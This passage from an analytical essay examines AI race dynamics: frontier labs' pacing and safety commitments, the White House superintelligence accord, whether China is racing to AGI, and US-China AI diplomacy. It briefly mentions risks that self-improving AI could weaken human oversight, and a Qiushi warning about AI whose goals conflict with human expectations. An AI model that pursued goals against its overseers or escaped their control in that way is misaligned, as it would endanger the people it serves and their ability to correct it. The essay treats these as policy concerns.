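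Aschenbrenner's arithmetic applies here too, and it causes a problem for the plan. Amodei thought an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but Anthropic's May paper described the American lead as "at least several months". With a lead of that size, democracies couldn't gain a year or two by slowing down on their own. They would have to widen the lead first, which is one reason Anthropic wants export controls, or persuade China to slow down too.

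So far, the labs don't seem to have come near this limit. A two-week training pause and a postponed release took up much less time than the lead over China provides. Competition at home therefore better explains why they haven't slowed down further.

### What the labs have done since

The heads of the other leading labs backed Amodei the same day. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the development of frontier AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

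David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they were after regulatory capture (rules that favour established companies) or playing election politics. Sacks wasn't alarmed himself. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic", and he wanted product liability, not an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. But his challenge was a fair test, since any of the labs could have slowed down on its own. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

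Most of the commitments since then have been about inspection rather than the pace of AI development. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals and had begun working with evaluators by November. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also pointed out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

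On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
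- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models, so a company could honour all of them and still race its competitors.

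In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to rule out full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

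### Can competition raise standards instead?

Amodei has a more hopeful theory of competition, which he calls the race to the top. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure then spreads it. He doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

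That is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, but other evidence supports it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have now adopted one. Some companies have introduced similar filters against bioweapons requests. Laws in California and New York, and the EU's AI Act, drew on these voluntary frameworks. Altman accepted the idea of embedded evaluators within days.

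All of these measures are fairly cheap compared with stopping development. Anthropic says it could introduce its current safeguards at reasonable cost. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard, but only if the cost is comparable, and it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. It dropped its commitment to pause, which could have cost it much more. So the race to the top seems to work for precautions that a company can take without falling behind, but the race premise is about precautions that take time.

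One company's looser safety commitments can also lead others to loosen theirs. In October 2024, Anthropic widened its escape clause for cases where rivals are careless. OpenAI published a similar clause six months later, though that could be a coincidence. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and imitation of unsafe choices was the clearest effect in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

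Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that commits to caution can slow its rivals down, but only if they believe the commitment. Anthropic made its commitments harder to believe when it withdrew its promise to pause.

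## Is China racing to AGI, and could talk of a race create one?

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to get there first. Some Americans have long claimed that it is. According to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman made the claim in 2017, when he asked US intelligence officials for billions of dollars to help OpenAI match what he called China's "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

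### What the Chinese government wants

China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the plan's target for the size of the AI industry was only slightly above what market forecasters later projected. Such a target suggests ordinary industrial ambition rather than a bid for superintelligence.

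The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, first used the term "AGI" in spring 2023. But the Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a couple of months later a People's Daily article explained it as AI that can do many tasks. The industry ministry then invited bids for "AGI" projects with data centres of just 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000, and put AGI in the same funding round as the metaverse. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, collected this evidence in early 2025 for a staged debate between a believer in the race and a sceptic. It judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

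Later policy documents fit that verdict. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about applying AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer notes. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing had also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China's leader starts nationalising AI research in mid-2026.

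China is clearly competing with the US in AI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and that China must master high-end chips. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi, wrote that AI was the "strategic commanding height" of great-power competition. But a country can compete for factories, exports and military uses without believing that the first to reach AGI will overpower everyone else, and the race premise depends on that belief.

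### What companies and investors want

The founders are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI the company's ultimate goal. But Robin Li of Baidu thought even the most powerful models were far from AGI, and several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body.

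Chinese investors have put up much less money than American investors. Zhipu, one of the leading start-ups, had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of AI support over five years, but the money also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. DeepSeek's success changed some minds. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known venture capitalist who had called AGI advocates "delusional", said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI.

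In ChinaTalk's debate, the believer blamed American export controls for the shortage of large Chinese clusters. The sceptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small, often underused sites, because nobody was confident enough in AGI to pool them. If the believer is right, China would race if it could and the controls are holding it back, whereas the sceptic's account implies that the controls are partly aimed at a project that didn't exist.

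### The shift in late 2026

Chinese researchers now talk openly about recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, a group from leading universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", which set out five stages towards AI that improves without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

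On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose goals conflict with what people expect of it, and that such AI could endanger humanity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language about existential risk. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. He had the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

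ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would change its mind if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their public tone. The tone has begun to change, but there is no good evidence yet of centralisation. It is also unclear what a government that believes in an intelligence explosion would do. Aschenbrenner expected such a government to want to get superintelligence first, while Katzke and Futerman thought it would have good reason to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

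### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead is probably several months in models and much longer in computing power, though most estimates come from people with a stake in the answer. Anthropic's May 2026 estimate of "at least several months" appeared in a paper arguing for tighter export controls. Brookings has less of a stake, and its *China is running multiple AI races* reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, about four months after GPT-5 and a few weeks after Gemini 3.

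That comparison may make the Chinese labs look stronger than they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported "distillation" by Chinese competitors, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings thinks this explains only part of the progress, since Chinese labs have also published real innovations. But a lab can't distil a model that its rival keeps private. If American companies used their best systems internally to speed up research, their lead could grow without showing in any comparison of released models.

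The gap in hardware is easier to see. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba's plan from early 2025, then the largest ever by a private Chinese company, came to about $17.5 billion a year, roughly a ninth of that average, though Alibaba may have raised its spending since. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was defending the administration's chip policy, said that China's home-grown chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

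Because of the hardware gap, an American lab could move a good deal of its computing power to alignment research and still have more left for capabilities than its Chinese rivals, though it might not have more than other American labs.

### The charge that the race is overstated

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in the passages recommending that the US race to build it. He argued that the commission would have printed solid evidence for Helberg's claim if it had any, though he didn't rule out that China was racing.

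Transformer traces how companies have used the same claim. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the White House's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

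The race argument can be self-interested and still be true, and Transformer accepts that some of its proponents believe it. Its bigger weakness is that people use it to support opposing policies, so it isn't much help in choosing between them. Anthropic uses the race to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh specifically criticised the idea of a race towards decisive advantage. He thinks it misdescribes what China is doing and could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

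Aschenbrenner predicted that the Communist Party would wake up to AGI, not that it already had, so the lack of a Chinese AGI project in 2024 or 2025 doesn't refute him. The *Qiushi* article gives his prediction some support, but it doesn't help Helberg, who was talking about the present. Because Aschenbrenner's prediction has no date, though, almost nothing can count against it. It is consistent with continued inaction by Beijing, and Chinese action on AGI would confirm it even if American policy had prompted that action.

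The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered Lovely with a different objection to racing. He cited Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had met Chinese officials, investors and researchers. Hsu reported that they had no interest in an AI arms race and were confident that China could catch up a few years after any breakthrough. Gwern argued that if the US reached AGI a year early, other countries would know it was possible and start their own crash programmes. The US would then have a year to sabotage them, bomb them, buy them off or do nothing, and he doubted that advocates of racing had a plan for any of these. Aschenbrenner does have a plan, which is to offer shared benefits once America is clearly winning. But a US victory meant to end the race could still start one, as Gwern argued.

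### How talk of a race could start one

The argument that talk of a race could create one has four steps. First, American officials describe AI as a contest the US must win and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders conclude that the US wants to hold their country back, so they spend more on their own chips and models. Americans then cite that spending as proof that China was racing all along. Finally, politicians on both sides treat regulation as a handicap and drop it.

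Some evidence supports the second step. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the UN accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the last step, the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it is self-defeating because a rival soon copies the technology, and both countries are left without the rules.

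His American evidence is strong. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to adopt "European-style regulations". But race talk sometimes justifies a decision without causing it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right, but Trump had promised the repeal before the election, so R1 can't have been the reason for it.

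The Chinese evidence is thinner, and Abiri acknowledges that it is circumstantial because Beijing deliberates in private. His main example is the 2023 rules on generative AI. The final version dropped a blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and censorship. A government might soften a clumsy draft to help its own industry whether or not it felt threatened. Baidu still had to wait months in 2023 for permission to release its chatbot to the public.

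The most direct evidence is a single anecdote in Transformer. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the US is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### The missile gap

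Critics of the race often compare it to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the US. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about Soviet production. According to Lovely, the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a massive military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the US had dozens.

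So a false belief about a rival can drive a real buildup. Lovely doesn't trace how the Soviets responded, though, so his example shows only half of the loop. The mistake was also easier to correct than a mistake about AGI would be, because intelligence agencies could look for missiles. A picture of a Chinese data centre doesn't show whether its owner is trying to build superintelligence or improve consumer apps.

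### Which Chinese decisions can be traced to Washington?

Some of China's AI and semiconductor policies clearly can't be explained as reactions to the 2022 US chip controls. China set up its first big semiconductor fund in 2014 and published its AI plan in 2017. The AI+ Initiative is mostly a response to slow growth and an ageing population.

China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips is only partly a response to American export controls. Xi was already warning about dependence on foreign technology in 2018, and he later used the controls as proof that he had been right. The Chinese labs' focus on efficient models owes more to the controls, because they had to get by with fewer chips.

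The case of Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that relaxing export controls doesn't easily reverse the loop. According to Brookings, when the US relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. Bessent complained in November of a "paucity of orders". American restrictions may have convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American chips, and relaxing one of them wasn't enough to change its mind.

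Chinese developers' interest in recursive self-improvement looks more like imitation of American labs than a reaction to American politicians. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes them trying to close the gap as Anthropic reported that its Mythos model was edging towards this capability. They would probably have done the same if no one in Washington had mentioned a race. The argument that talk of a race creates one is therefore fairly convincing for chips but much less so for AGI.

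### Would either government slow down?

JD Vance gave the clearest statement of the race premise by a senior official. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Three months earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, he had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

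Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Even so, the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, the first under Trump.

Both governments confirmed that Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a communication channel for AI incidents, but their accounts differ slightly. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers only to "AI" and describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits,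 with no mention of limits on development.

A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country builds AI. By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The two sides moved closer on only some issues in November. On 16 November, the day of the *Qiushi* warning, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and afterwards announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither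 government has explained how that would work. China's record of the meeting adds little.

Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead. The agreement was probably possible because keeping a human in charge of an attack doesn't slow down the development of the next model. Like the labs, the two governments have so far agreed to precautions that don't set them back in the race. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) had taken much the same view in September, arguing that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to discuss.

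Many in China see a slowdown as a way of preserving American dominance. After Amodei's September essay on pacing, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering" and confrontation. Analysts quoted in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, went further. One said that the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers, and another said that established companies could afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers.

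China has commercial reasons to object, since its open-weight models now account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and strict release rules could hurt them. But the complaint about dominance has a basis in Amodei's own essay, where he supports chip controls and says that democracies must stay ahead. A slowdown on those terms would require China to accept second place for as long as the slowdown lasted, so Beijing would have little reason to agree even if Amodei is sincere about safety.
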